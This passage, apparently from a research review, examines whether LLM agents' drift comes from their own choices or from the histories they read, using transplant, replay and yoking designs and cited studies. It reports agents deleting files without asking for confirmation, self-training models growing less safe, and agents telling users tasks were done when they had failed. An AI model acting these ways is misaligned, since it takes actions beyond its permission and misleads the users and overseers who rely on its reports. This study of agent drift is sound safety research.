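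Names can also reveal who wrote the notes. If the notes contain "Atlas removed the files directly" and the recipient's prompt begins "You are Beacon", the recipient can tell that it is reading about another agent. Because the prompts differ, the recipient isn't an exact copy of the donor, and its score may well differ too. That difference would show the effect of reading about another agent's choices, but not that making those choices changed the donor in a way the notes don't capture.

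Retrieval settings are easier to overlook. A recipient that retrieves five notes per task will read different memories from a donor that retrieves ten. Even with the same settings, a system that ranks recent entries higher may select different notes if the experimenter tests the recipient a week later. Some systems also track how often the agent has used each entry, and copying only the text would lose those counts.

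The experimenter can check for most of these problems by saving each model's full input and comparing the two records character by character. Any difference at the start of a test could explain a difference in behaviour. Alternating donor and recipient trials also helps, in case the company that runs the model changes it partway through the experiment.

Transplanting notes between exact copies of an agent is still a useful check on the experimental setup. If, over ten runs of forty tasks each, the donor asks for confirmation in 55% of tasks and its supposed copy in 70%, something other than the notes almost certainly differs.

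### Transplant, replay and live yoking

An experimenter can learn something new from yoking only if the two agents could diverge. One way to make this possible is to have the yoked agent do more of the work.

| Design | What the recipient receives | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory transplant | The donor's finished notes | Takes the tests |
| Event replay | The donor's events in order | Writes its own notes, then takes the tests |
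| Live yoking | The results of the donor's actions, turn by turn | Chooses actions and writes notes, then takes the tests |

A transplant becomes informative if the recipient has a different persona or runs on a different model. For example, an experimenter could copy the coding agent's notes into an agent whose prompt describes a cautious engineer. If this agent's rate of asking falls from 95% to 60%, the notes can change an agent that would probably never have written them. If the rate stays at 95%, the notes' effect depends on which agent reads them. Both results show how the notes affect the agent that reads them, but neither isolates the effect of having made the choices.

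In an event replay, even an exact copy of the donor won't write quite the same notes, which creates a subtle mismatch between the recipient's notes and the replayed actions. The donor's actions in session 6 depended on the notes it wrote in session 5, but the recipient gets those same actions whatever it wrote.

Suppose that after session 5 an agent writes a strongly worded note ("never ask this user") half the time and a mild one otherwise. It then has an 80% chance of not asking in session 6 if the note is strong and a 20% chance if the note is mild. Among donors that didn't ask in session 6, 80% will have the strong note. Their recipients replay the same events but write the strong note only 50% of the time. If the strong note lowers the final rate of asking by 20 points, these donors' final rate will be (0.8 − 0.5) × 20 = 6 points lower than their recipients', even though making the choices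 had no effect of its own.

If the experimenter uses all donors, including those that did ask in session 6, the average gap disappears as long as the effects of notes and events add up. But researchers tend to study the agents that drifted, which brings the gap back. Comparing recipients with one another is safer. For example, the experimenter can replay the same events to two groups of copies and describe the actions as the copy's own in only one group. The mismatch then affects both groups equally.

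Live yoking is closest to the animal experiments. The recipient chooses an action at each turn, but the environment returns the result of the donor's action. If the experimenter also replaces the recipient's action with the donor's in the transcript, the transcript no longer contains the recipient's own choice. When the recipient is an exact copy of the donor, this version is equivalent to an event replay but takes more computation, though it does show how often the recipient would have acted as the donor did.

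If the recipient's own actions stay in the transcript, the two agents' histories can differ. The recipient might ask "Shall I delete the old branch?" and find that the branch is already gone, because the donor deleted it. A recipient that sees this often could reasonably conclude that its actions make no difference, as the yoked dogs were once thought to have done. It could also conclude that the software is broken. The experimenter should record how many turns contain a contradiction and check whether the recipient's behaviour changes mainly after those turns.

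### Church's bias among copies and personas

Church's bias arises when a subject's sensitivity to events is related to how many events it produces. Using exact copies of an agent removes the between-subject part of this bias, because copies with the same weights, prompt and starting memory begin equally sensitive. A within-subject part remains as the mismatch in the event replay, because the donor's notes and later events developed together and the recipient's did not.

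Giving the agents different personas brings back the between-subject part. Suppose half the agents have a bold persona, which leads them to often skip asking questions, and each succeeds ten times without asking. Each of these successes lowers the agent's rate of asking by 3 points. The other half have a cautious persona. Each succeeds twice without asking, and each of these successes lowers its rate by 1 point.

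As donors, the bold agents drift by 30 points and the cautious ones by 2, an average of 16. If the experimenter pairs donors and recipients at random, the recipients get an average of six successes and drift by an average of 2 points per success, so their average drift is 12. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the way the personas are paired, although it looks like an effect of choosing.

Pairing each donor with a recipient that has the same persona removes the gap. It's nearly impossible to match rabbits this closely, but it's easy with software agents. Experimenters can still run mixed pairs to test whether a bold agent's history affects a cautious agent, as long as they exclude those results when estimating the effect of choosing.

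### What an agent's own choices could do

So far "the agent's own choices" has been vague. An agent's choices could contribute to its drift by three routes, which need different experiments:

- **Selection.** The agent's actions determine which events occur.
- **Recording.** The agent decides what to write down about those events.
- **Attribution.** The agent later reads that it made the choice itself.

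A transplant between exact copies of an agent holds selection, recording and attribution constant, because the recipient gets a record that the donor has already selected and recorded, with the same attribution.

To test for selection, the experimenter could let one group of copies decide in each session whether to ask for confirmation, and impose the decision at random on a second group. In each session, the second group should ask as often, on average, as the first. If early choices reinforce themselves, copies in the first group will diverge from one another more than copies in the second.

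Suppose a free agent is equally likely to ask or not ask in its first session, then repeats that first choice in 80% of later sessions. Over thirty sessions, free agents will ask in 15 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. If a coin decides every session separately, the average is still 15, but the standard deviation is only 2.7. Comparing only the averages would miss the effect. The experimenter also needs to give every agent the value tests to see whether the drift scores spread out as well.

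Researchers can test the effect of recording by keeping the events fixed and changing how they are recorded. A separate model with a neutral prompt could write the notes for each session, or the agent could load the raw transcripts instead. Liang and colleagues compared the agent's own notes with transcripts and usually found that the notes had a larger effect. Using an exact copy of the agent as the note-taker would achieve little, because the copy would produce the same range of notes. The replacement has to follow different instructions or use a different model.

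### Breaking the link between an action and its result

Selection matters partly because an agent's actions are related to their results. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), Wu and Xiao found a way to remove that relation while changing almost nothing else. They trained pairs of small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At the start of each episode, each agent saw a private piece of information that it had to tell its partner, using one of seven symbols per step. One symbol meant silence, and the others carried a small penalty.

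The agents also received an echo of their own last message. During training, the researchers replaced the echo with a random symbol a quarter of the time. The agents learned to speak again when the echo didn't match what they had meant to send, and these repeated messages helped their partners.

An agent might react this way to any symbol on the extra line, even one unrelated to its own message. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained a yoked group whose feedback came from the same agent at the same step of a different episode. Each symbol appeared as often as before, as did silence and corruption, but the feedback was unrelated to the current episode. They also trained agents with no echo, and agents that received both partners' messages in random order without labels.

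For actions that depended on the partner's information, the table gives the increase in accuracy when the agents could communicate. It also gives the change in an agent's probability of speaking after the researchers altered the agent's own message in the feedback.

| Feedback during training | Accuracy gained by communicating | Change in speaking |
|---|---|---|
| True echo | 54.2 points | +23.1 points |
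| Same agent's message from another episode | 52.5 points | About 0 |
| No echo | 52.4 points | About 0 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled | 52.2 points | +23.5 points |

The yoked agents learned to ignore a feedback line that carried no information. They hadn't failed to learn in general, since they communicated almost as well as the others. The networks were tiny, and the experiment measured how agents repair messages, which has little to do with values. But it's a good model for other yoked controls, because it shows how to keep the frequency of each kind of feedback while breaking its link to what the agent has just done.

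With the coding agent, an experimenter could run many copies through the same thirty sessions and swap the user's reactions between runs, always taking the reaction from the same session number. Across runs, each session would keep the same mix of praise and complaints, but an agent's decision to ask would no longer affect which one it got. The reactions would need to fit either decision, as "that took too long" does, because "thanks for checking first" makes no sense to an agent that didn't check.

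Removing names from messages may not hide who wrote them. The agents that received unlabelled messages reacted far more strongly to changes in their own messages than to changes in their partner's, which produced an increase of only 7.0 points. They had therefore learned to tell the messages apart without a label. A language model might similarly recognise its own notes by their style or content.

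### Reading that the choice was one's own

An experimenter can test attribution by changing only who acted in a note. "I removed the files without asking, and nothing went wrong" becomes "another agent removed the files without asking, and nothing went wrong". A third version might read "I removed the files without asking, as instructed, and nothing went wrong". If the agent drifts more after the first version than after the other two, it is responding to having made the choice itself.

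The relabelled note may also carry different information. Another agent may have had wider permissions, in which case its success is weaker evidence of what the reader is allowed to do. The experimenter can reduce this problem by stating in every version that the two agents run on the same model and have the same permissions and user.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a relabelling test of this kind. A language model answered a question, received advice from another model and then gave a final answer. It changed its mind 17.2% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 33.2% when the answer was hidden. When the researchers presented the first answer as another model's, the bias towards it disappeared. Attribution can therefore affect whether a model keeps its answer, at least within a single conversation. The test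 does not show whether attribution also affects how a model weighs safety against speed.

Editing an agent's record works better than contradicting it. If an experimenter tells an agent that another agent made its choices, but the old notes still say "I", the experiment mostly tests whether the agent reads carefully. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek-V3 choose between two responses and then told it that it had preferred the other one. It caught the false claim in 99 of 100 cases, which is unsurprising because its original choice was still in the conversation. In the remaining case, where its preference had been weak, it accepted the claim and argued for the response it had rejected.

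### GPT-4o and the illusion of choice

The best-known experiment on attribution draws on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position, and they move further if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o does the same. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but the figures here come from its preprint.

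In the main experiment, the researchers ran GPT-4o 900 times, with 150 runs in each of six conditions. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay. In the choice conditions, the researchers told the model that it could "freely choose" which side to argue, but that they already had more essays of one kind and the other would be more useful. In the no-choice conditions, they demanded one kind. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point questions. The researchers introduced these as an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay.

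The table shows how far the average rating moved from that of the matching control group, in standard deviations of the ratings across the experiment.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |
| Gap between the two | 1.76 | 2.32 |

About three-quarters of the gap appeared without any offer of choice, and the offer added roughly 0.3 in each direction. The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays for quality and positivity, in case GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result. They concluded that the model shows a functional analogue of a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

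Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argued in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the experiment needs no such explanation. Everything a language model has read in a conversation can affect its next answer, and small changes in wording can have large effects. They repeated the simpler of the original studies in three versions, with the essay sometimes written by GPT-4o and sometimes supplied by the user. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay every time, even when the whole exchange was a single message and only a tag indicated who had written the essay.

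This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to have written an essay to be swayed by it. It doesn't explain the extra effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether the model had a choice. An effect that appears under every authorship label could still be larger under some labels than others. Lehr and colleagues rejected the accusation that they had treated the model as human, and wrote in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had new data that invalidated the critics' evidence.

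The exact-copy argument narrows the disagreement, because a model with fixed weights can still respond differently to the different prompts in the choice and no-choice runs. The difference between the runs suggests that GPT-4o responded to text describing a free choice, but it doesn't show that the act of choosing had an effect beyond the text. Even the effect of the description is uncertain, because the choice prompts were also more polite and gave a reason for the request.

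The experimenter could transplant each finished essay, placing it after both kinds of prompt so that it appears once as a free choice and once as an order. If the difference in ratings remained, it would have to come from the prompts, because the essays would be identical. Changing only the words about choice, and keeping the reason and tone the same, would then isolate the effect of attribution.

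Models may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its textbook result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested conformity, the tendency to agree with a group that is obviously wrong. No model conformed measurably when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, gpt-oss-120B conformed on most trials, but two Llama models were unaffected. Essay writing followed by an attitude survey is almost as well known, so a test of attribution in an agent's memory would be more convincing if it looked like ordinary work.

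### Agents that learn in their weights

The exact-copy argument also applies to an agent that retrains itself on its experiences. Two copies that start with the same weights and train on the same data, in the same order and with the same random settings, end up with the same weights. Learning makes yoking informative only if the agents differ at the start, if chance affects their training differently, or if the recipient's data stops matching its behaviour as it learns.

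Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based the design of *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* on Held and Hein's kitten experiment. An active agent played Atari games and learned from its own play. A passive agent with the same architecture but different random starting weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to play well, even though the active agent had learned to play well from the same data. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 games.

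The likely cause is that each agent makes its own mistakes. Suppose the passive agent overrates a move that the active agent hardly ever makes. If it were playing, it would try the move, lose points and correct its estimate. Because it only watches, it rarely sees the move's result and has little chance to correct the mistake. Markant and Gureckis gave much the same explanation for people, whose questions test their own hypotheses. When Ostrovski and colleagues had the active agent make more random moves, the data included more of the neglected moves, and the passive agent did better relative to its partner.

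Another version of the experiment began with identical weights. The researchers trained one agent, then split it into an active copy, which stopped learning, and a passive copy, which continued to train on data from the active copy's play. The passive copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The data had matched its behaviour perfectly at the start, but no longer did once training changed that behaviour.

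When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared. Testing these intermediate amounts is more useful than comparing all with nothing because it shows how much self-generated experience an agent needs.

Game scores aren't values, and these agents learned very differently from a language model that reads its notes. Wu and Xiao's more recent yoked agents also learned in their weights, and the relation between an agent's behaviour and its data again affected what it learned. The same approach would suit the self-training models that Shao and colleagues tested, all of which became less safe. A researcher could train copies of one model on different mixtures of their own output and another model's, keeping the tasks and the amount of data the same. If safety fell faster in copies trained on more of their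 own output, the fact that they had produced the data themselves would be a plausible cause, provided the two models' outputs were equally safe to begin with.

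## Experiments in which agents received histories they did not produce

Copying an agent's memory into an exact copy of that agent reveals nothing about the effect of its choices, so a useful transplant needs a donor and recipient that differ in some other way. In four studies from 2026, researchers gave agents a history from an agent with a different persona, one from a different model, or one the researchers had written. None of the studies measured values directly, but they show how closely agents follow a history they did not produce and which parts of it they follow.

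### Measuring how far a recipient moves

In the earlier example of the cautious engineer, the coding agent's notes lowered the recipient's rate of asking for confirmation from 95% to 60%. Interpreting this 35-point fall requires knowing the donor's own rate. If the donor asks in 55% of tasks, the recipient has moved most of the way towards it, but if the donor asks in only 10%, the recipient has moved less than halfway.

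The *normalised shift* expresses this as a fraction:

π = (recipient with donor's history − recipient's baseline) / (donor's baseline − recipient's baseline)

With a donor at 55%, π = (60 − 95) / (55 − 95) = 0.875. With a donor at 10%, π is about 0.41. A value of 0 means the recipient behaves as it did before, and 1 means it behaves like the donor. π is negative if the recipient moves away from the donor and greater than 1 if it overshoots.

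*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to study agents whose language model changes partway through a series of tasks. The drift score compares a model that continues from the donor's history with the same agent with an empty memory, but this study compared it with the same model continuing from a history of its own. The choice of baseline affects the result. If the cautious engineer asks in 95% of tasks with no memory but in 85% after thirty sessions of its own, the own-history baseline gives (60 − 85) / (55 − 85), or 0.83.

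The formula is unreliable when the donor and recipient have similar baselines. If the donor's baseline is 55% and the recipient's is 57%, a recipient that scores 53% by chance has a normalised shift of 2. Choi and colleagues therefore excluded comparisons in which the baselines differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Even a large and precise shift toward the donor's behavior doesn't prove that the recipient copied the donor. In one test, Choi and colleagues swapped histories between two models, replaced the donor's transcripts with summaries, and counted the recipient's web searches. The smaller model, which normally searched less, shifted toward its donor (4.04), while the larger model shifted away from its donor (−3.93). Both models searched more when they worked from summaries, although copying would be expected to make the larger model search less. An experiment that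 tested only the smaller model as the recipient would have missed this problem.

### An authoritarian agent's memory in ordinary agents

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study closest to a memory transplant in the strict sense. The researchers simulated a society of fifty agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona, described in its prompt, and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no assigned task. They could post in public, send private messages or join group chats, and they decided whom to contact. At set times the researchers saved every agent's complete state and tested a copy outside the simulation, so the tests could not affect the simulation itself.

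In a separate run, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They tested the agents on a personality battery of 40 tasks, which yields 105 measures, and the new agent scored about 14 standard deviations outside the group of ordinary agents. They then replaced an ordinary agent's memory with the authoritarian agent's (a memory transplant) or replaced its persona instead (a persona transplant). Twenty ordinary agents underwent both transplants, each at ten saved points, for almost 16,000 test sessions.

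The table gives each combination's average distance from the centre of the ordinary agents' scores, scaled so that 1 is the greatest distance the authoritarian agent reached.

| Persona | Memory | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues describe both transplants as moving the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. With the first and last rows as baselines, the normalised shift is 0.59 for memory and 0.53 for persona. The memory transplant moved the recipient farther in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference was small, at 0.037 (standard deviation 0.067 across pairs, p = 0.022), or about a tenth of the distance that either transplant covered. The first pair studied showed no detectable difference.

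The evidence is also narrower than the number of pairs suggests, because all twenty had the same authoritarian donor. The result held for many recipients, but the experiment didn't test a different donor. An agent with a less extreme persona might write notes that barely affect recipients, or a vivid set of experiences might outweigh any persona. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Results varied more across pairs in the persona transplants, where the persona was always the same and the memories differed (standard deviation 0.075), than in the memory transplants, where the memory was always the same and the personas differed (0.043). Differences between ordinary agents' memories therefore seem to have mattered more than differences between their personas.

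The effects of persona and memory also overlapped. The interaction formula for two categories of memory, applied here, gives 0.898 − 0.604 − 0.567 + 0.187 = −0.086. Each transplant alone had slightly more than half the effect of both together. This is only a rough guide because distances don't add up exactly, but some overlap is to be expected, because the authoritarian agent wrote its notes in its own style, about events its behaviour had helped to cause. An ordinary agent that reads them is therefore exposed to the authoritarian persona as well as a record of what happened. To separate the two, an experimenter could replay the authoritarian agent's events to an agent with an ordinary persona and let that agent write the notes.

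Distance from the group's centre is an imperfect measure of movement towards the donor, because an agent can move away from it in many directions. A two-dimensional plot places the mixed agents between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, which supports the researchers' reading. But notes that clash with an agent's persona might make its answers unusual whoever wrote them. Giving the same battery to ordinary agents that carry another ordinary agent's memory would show how much of the shift comes from that clash.

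The battery measures personality, which overlaps with values, especially in authoritarian attitudes. A single distance calculated from 105 measures can't show whether those attitudes changed or the agents mainly changed their style.

### Transplants inside a running simulation

Answers to a test battery may not match what an agent does, so Alisch and colleagues also restarted the simulation from a saved point with two agents' memories and conversation histories swapped. Each agent kept its own persona. The first pair was the authoritarian agent and one ordinary agent, and the simulation ran for 24 hours after the swap.

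The ordinary agent took 49 actions in a control run with its own state and none when given the authoritarian agent's state. The authoritarian agent took none in its control run and four when given the ordinary agent's state. With the other agent's state, each agent's reasoning before every turn was closer in wording to the other agent's than to its own in the control run (45 turns for the ordinary agent and 43 for the authoritarian agent).

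This result is not decisive because the authoritarian agent had already fallen silent before the transplant, so the main behaviour its recipient adopted was doing nothing. A language model that reads many consecutive turns in which an agent does nothing may well do nothing itself, whatever its persona. The live test also moved the conversation history with the memory, while the test battery had involved only the memory store.

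A second pair, Leonard and Jacquelynn, gives better evidence because both agents were active. Leonard wrote to other agents far more often than Jacquelynn did. When given Leonard's memory and conversation history, Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in the control run. About 37% of the 1,148 went to Leonard's regular contacts and 10% to Jacquelynn's own regular contact, who had previously received all of her messages to particular agents.

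For this pair the researchers also did the reverse, exchanging the personas and leaving the memories in place. They then averaged the results over all the affected agents with an index that has the same formula as the normalised shift:

| Behaviour | Memory and conversation exchanged | Persona exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
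| Traits expressed in writing | 0.53 | −0.05 |

The memory and conversation history determined how the agents communicated, while the persona influenced how active they were as much as the history did. But the exact values deserve little weight, because those in the middle column are averages over at most four agents and those in the last column over at most two, all from one simulation.

After the exchange of memories, agents' choice of contacts moved only 0.32 of the way toward the donor's, partly because the transplant left each agent following the same accounts on the simulated platforms. Leonard's persona, given Jacquelynn's memory, still received posts from Leonard's regular contact and kept answering them. State outside the memory store can therefore keep a recipient from behaving more like its donor.

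### Transcripts passed from one model to another

Choi and colleagues changed the model and kept everything else about the agent the same. They used series of linked tasks, such as a shopping series in which an agent had to buy six compatible products from one budget, one product per session. The other main series involved planning a trip for a growing group of travellers and answering research questions through web searches. One model handled the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a series, and a second model then took over with the full transcript, including the first model's reasoning.

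The recipients picked up many of the donors' habits. When each model worked from its own history, Qwen3.5-4B used an average of 3.8 words per product search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. After taking over from the larger model, the smaller one moved 94% of the way to the larger model's average (a normalised shift of 0.94), to about 7.9 words. The larger model moved 85% of the way in the other direction, to about 4.5 words. The recipients also picked up reasoning habits, such as how often a model mentioned the budget or said that it would verify something.

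These shifts are probably larger than they would be for a typical behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed the features, and the researchers mostly kept those that clearly distinguished the two Qwen models. If the models had barely differed on a feature, the recipient would have had little to copy. Each condition was run only once.

Success rates moved in the same direction as the habits. A weak model generally did better after a strong one had handled the earlier sessions, and a strong model did worse after a weak one. The small Qwen model's success rate in shopping rose by roughly 35 percentage points when it inherited the larger model's history. Across all model pairs and series, the change in the recipient's success rate correlated at 0.93 with the gap in ability between donor and recipient.

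These effects might have come from the donor's success rather than its habits, because a stronger donor leaves behind better purchases and more correct answers, which make later tasks easier for any agent. To address this, Choi and colleagues kept only the cases in which the donor and the recipient's own earlier run had succeeded and failed in exactly the same sessions. The effects in this subset were smaller but in the same direction, and the correlation was still 0.91.

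Matching on success removes part of the problem. In the shopping series, a session succeeds only if the agent buys one specific product, so two successful sessions end with the same purchase, but two failed sessions can end with different wrong products, one of which may leave less money or conflict with more of the later items. The matched cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a weak and a strong model will most often have identical records on series that are very easy or very hard. The subset may therefore exclude the tasks on which a donor's habits matter most.

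### Removing the reasoning or summarising the transcript

Choi and colleagues edited the donor's history when they swapped it, to find out which part transmits the donor's habits. In one version, they deleted the donor's reasoning and kept the actions, their results and the final answers. In another, Qwen3.5-27B replaced each session's transcript with a summary. The table gives the normalised shift for the two Qwen models in shopping.

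| Habit | Recipient | Full transcript | Reasoning deleted | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | Large | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Words per search | Small | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Stating a plan | Large | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stating a plan | Small | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Mentioning the budget | Large | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Mentioning the budget | Small | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

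The larger model seems to copy the kind of text it can see in the history. Deleting the small model's reasoning changed the larger model's reasoning habits more than the wording of its searches. It completely stopped copying the small model's way of stating plans, but it still wrote much shorter searches, because the small model's searches remained in the history. When summaries hid the searches too, the shift shrank further.

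These edits also removed useful information. The next table gives the average share of later tasks that the recipient completed, across shopping, travel planning and web research.

| Donor | Recipient | Full transcript | Reasoning deleted | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
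| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

Strong recipients did best with a summary of a weak donor's work, and weak recipients did best with a strong donor's full transcript. When the donor's reasoning was deleted, the small model's result fell from 28.6% to 12.5%. The model may have lost a good example to follow, or it may have lost facts, since a donor's reasoning often contains intermediate results and checks of the task's constraints. Deleting the reasoning removes both, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. A version that kept every intermediate result in a neutral list would help to separate them.

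Choi and colleagues turned these results into a rule for agents that switch models repeatedly. Before a strong model takes over, the system summarises the weak model's sessions and leaves the strong model's own transcripts unchanged. The rule led to higher success than passing on full transcripts in all 16 combinations they tested. They describe the rule as aware of authorship, but it uses the author only as a guide to quality. The experiment doesn't test whether a model responds differently when it believes it wrote the transcript.

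In one exception, DeepSeek solved 44.9% of a set of physics problems when it continued from its own work and 52.7% when it continued from the work of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B. Most of the gain came from cases in which DeepSeek's own history included a session that ran out of space before finishing. In those cases, it solved 9.5% of the later problems with its own history and 28.6% with Qwen's. It also ran out of space less often with Qwen's history, in 9.3% of sessions compared with 16.7%.

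This could be a small example of an agent's own history perpetuating a fault, which stopped when a donor's history replaced it. But an unfinished session leaves the agent without a result that the next problem may need, and the donor's history may have supplied one. The set had only twenty series of problems, and the same swap did not improve performance in mathematics.

### Notes written by another model

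When donor and recipient run on different models, a transplant gives the recipient notes that come from another writer and may also be better or worse than its own. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) used a design that separates these two differences. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answered 160 questions per history from their own notes and from the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have known them from training.

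| Model answering | With Llama's notes | With Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Both models answered more accurately with Qwen's notes than with Llama's. Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it received Qwen's notes, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it received Llama's. An experiment that made only one of these swaps would have shown either that inherited notes raise accuracy or that they lower it. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5% for Llama's.

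If agents benefited specifically from reading their own notes, the two own-notes cells would score higher than the other two. They average 1.7 points higher (42.4% against 40.7%). But the study's main measure divides each score by the reader's accuracy with its own notes, and on that scale the own-notes cells average 1.5 points lower. Because the direction of the difference depends on the scale, there is little reason to think that own notes helped in themselves. Rewriting notes in the new reader's style brought no improvement, though the researchers describe that test as incomplete.

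When the models had to fill in a fixed form instead of writing free notes, accuracy hardly depended on which model did the writing. The form specified which facts to record, so the writer had much less to decide. Goyal and Ray designed it for these particular histories, and an agent's ordinary experience would be harder to record in a fixed form.

The study measured recall of facts, which has no direct bearing on values, but its design would transfer easily. Two models could each take value tests with their own notes and with the other's. The four scores would show whether a change in behaviour came from the notes, the model reading them, or the match between the two.

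### An agent's own earlier task and a hand-written one

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, come closest to comparing a history an agent produced with one it didn't. They studied what happens when a tool changes without warning. For example, an agent schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". If the agent uses the old name, the service accepts the request and stores a meeting with no participants.

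Six models each completed a task and then a similar one after such a change. They succeeded in only 46% of the later tasks, whereas agents with no earlier task succeeded in at least 88% when the documentation was complete. Agents with an earlier task usually repeated their old request without checking the documentation. Success fell to 33% with three earlier tasks in the conversation and to 26% with ten.

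The researchers then replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. In one version, the agent in the history read back the stored result to check it, and in the other it didn't.

| Earlier task | Agents that checked the result of the later task | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Hand-written, with a check | 84% | 88% |
| Hand-written, without a check | 17% | 58% |

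The last two rows show that other people's experience can also mislead agents, although the first two rows alone suggest that only their own does. The researchers wrote both of the histories in the last two rows, and removing the checking step lowered success by 30 points. Agents copied the procedure they saw, and a check allowed them to notice and correct the mistake.

Agents with the hand-written history succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 46% for agents with their own history. This difference is harder to explain, because the agents with the hand-written history checked their results less often. Checking can have rescued at most 17% of their runs, so in roughly 40% or more they must have used the new form of the request from the start. Agents with their own history did so in only about 20% of runs. Agents seem to have followed their own earlier request more closely than the version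 the researchers wrote.

Even the 12-point difference isn't a clean effect of authorship, because the histories also differed in content. An agent's own transcript included its reasoning, any searches of the documentation and its choice of wording, while the hand-written histories were short and uniform. By the exact-copy argument, an agent's own transcript would have had the same effect if the researchers had typed it out word for word, so the difference must come from something in the text. To find out what, a researcher could start from each agent's own transcript and edit one feature at a time, beginning with the checking step.

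The models also differed widely from these averages. Given their own earlier tasks as history, Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in 5% of tasks. A history that includes a check therefore cannot improve Qwen3.8-Flash's success rate, but it could greatly improve MiniMax-M3's. An effect of authorship on values could likewise occur in some models and not others, so studies of values need to report results for each model separately.

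Xu and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks correctly. A habit of checking one's work is related to carefulness, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents cared less about getting things right. In 347 of the 348 fully documented failures, the agent told the user that the task was done, apparently because the service had accepted its request.

### What each study held fixed

| Study | The same for both histories | What differed | What was measured |
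|---|---|---|---|
| Alisch and colleagues, test battery | Model and tests | Persona or memory | Personality scores |
| Alisch and colleagues, live test | Model and starting point of the simulation | Persona, or memory and conversation history | Activity, contacts and wording |
| Choi and colleagues | Recipient, tools and remaining tasks | The model that produced the history, and the results it left behind | Working habits and success |
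| Goyal and Ray | Events and questions | The model that wrote the notes | Recall of facts |
| Xu and colleagues | Models, tools and later tasks | Who wrote the earlier task, and the procedure in it | Success after a tool changed |

All of these comparisons differed in something besides whether the agent had made the choices itself. They still show that an agent given a donor's history can move a long way towards that donor, so at least some drift doesn't require the agent to have made any choices. The normalised shifts aren't comparable between studies, because the 0.59 for personality summarises 105 measures, while the values near 0.9 for shopping each describe a single habit that the researchers selected because the models differed on it.

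The findings appear to conflict over whether condensing a history weakens its influence. Choi and colleagues found that it did. Xu and colleagues also found that, after a tool change, success fell by 27 points when the earlier task survived only as a note, compared with 53 when the whole conversation remained. But Liang and colleagues usually found that notes changed behaviour more than transcripts did, and the authoritarian agent's notes alone moved ordinary agents more than halfway.

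The difference probably comes from what the writer of each summary or note chose to keep. The summaries in the model-swapping study were meant to preserve facts about the task, so they left out the donor's way of working. The permission notes turned one remark into a general rule, which is the part of the history most likely to affect later decisions. The results on tool changes fit this explanation, since 60% to 73% of the agents' notes recorded the outdated field or value. A short note can therefore have more influence than a full transcript if it preserves the one instruction that matters for the test.

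Results are also mixed on whether an agent's own history influences it more than a history from another source. Agents repeated their own outdated requests more often than hand-written ones, but two models recalled facts about equally well from their own notes and from each other's. Both results could hold if agents readily imitate their own past actions but recall a fact no better for having written it down themselves. The results could equally be due to differences between the texts that the agents read.

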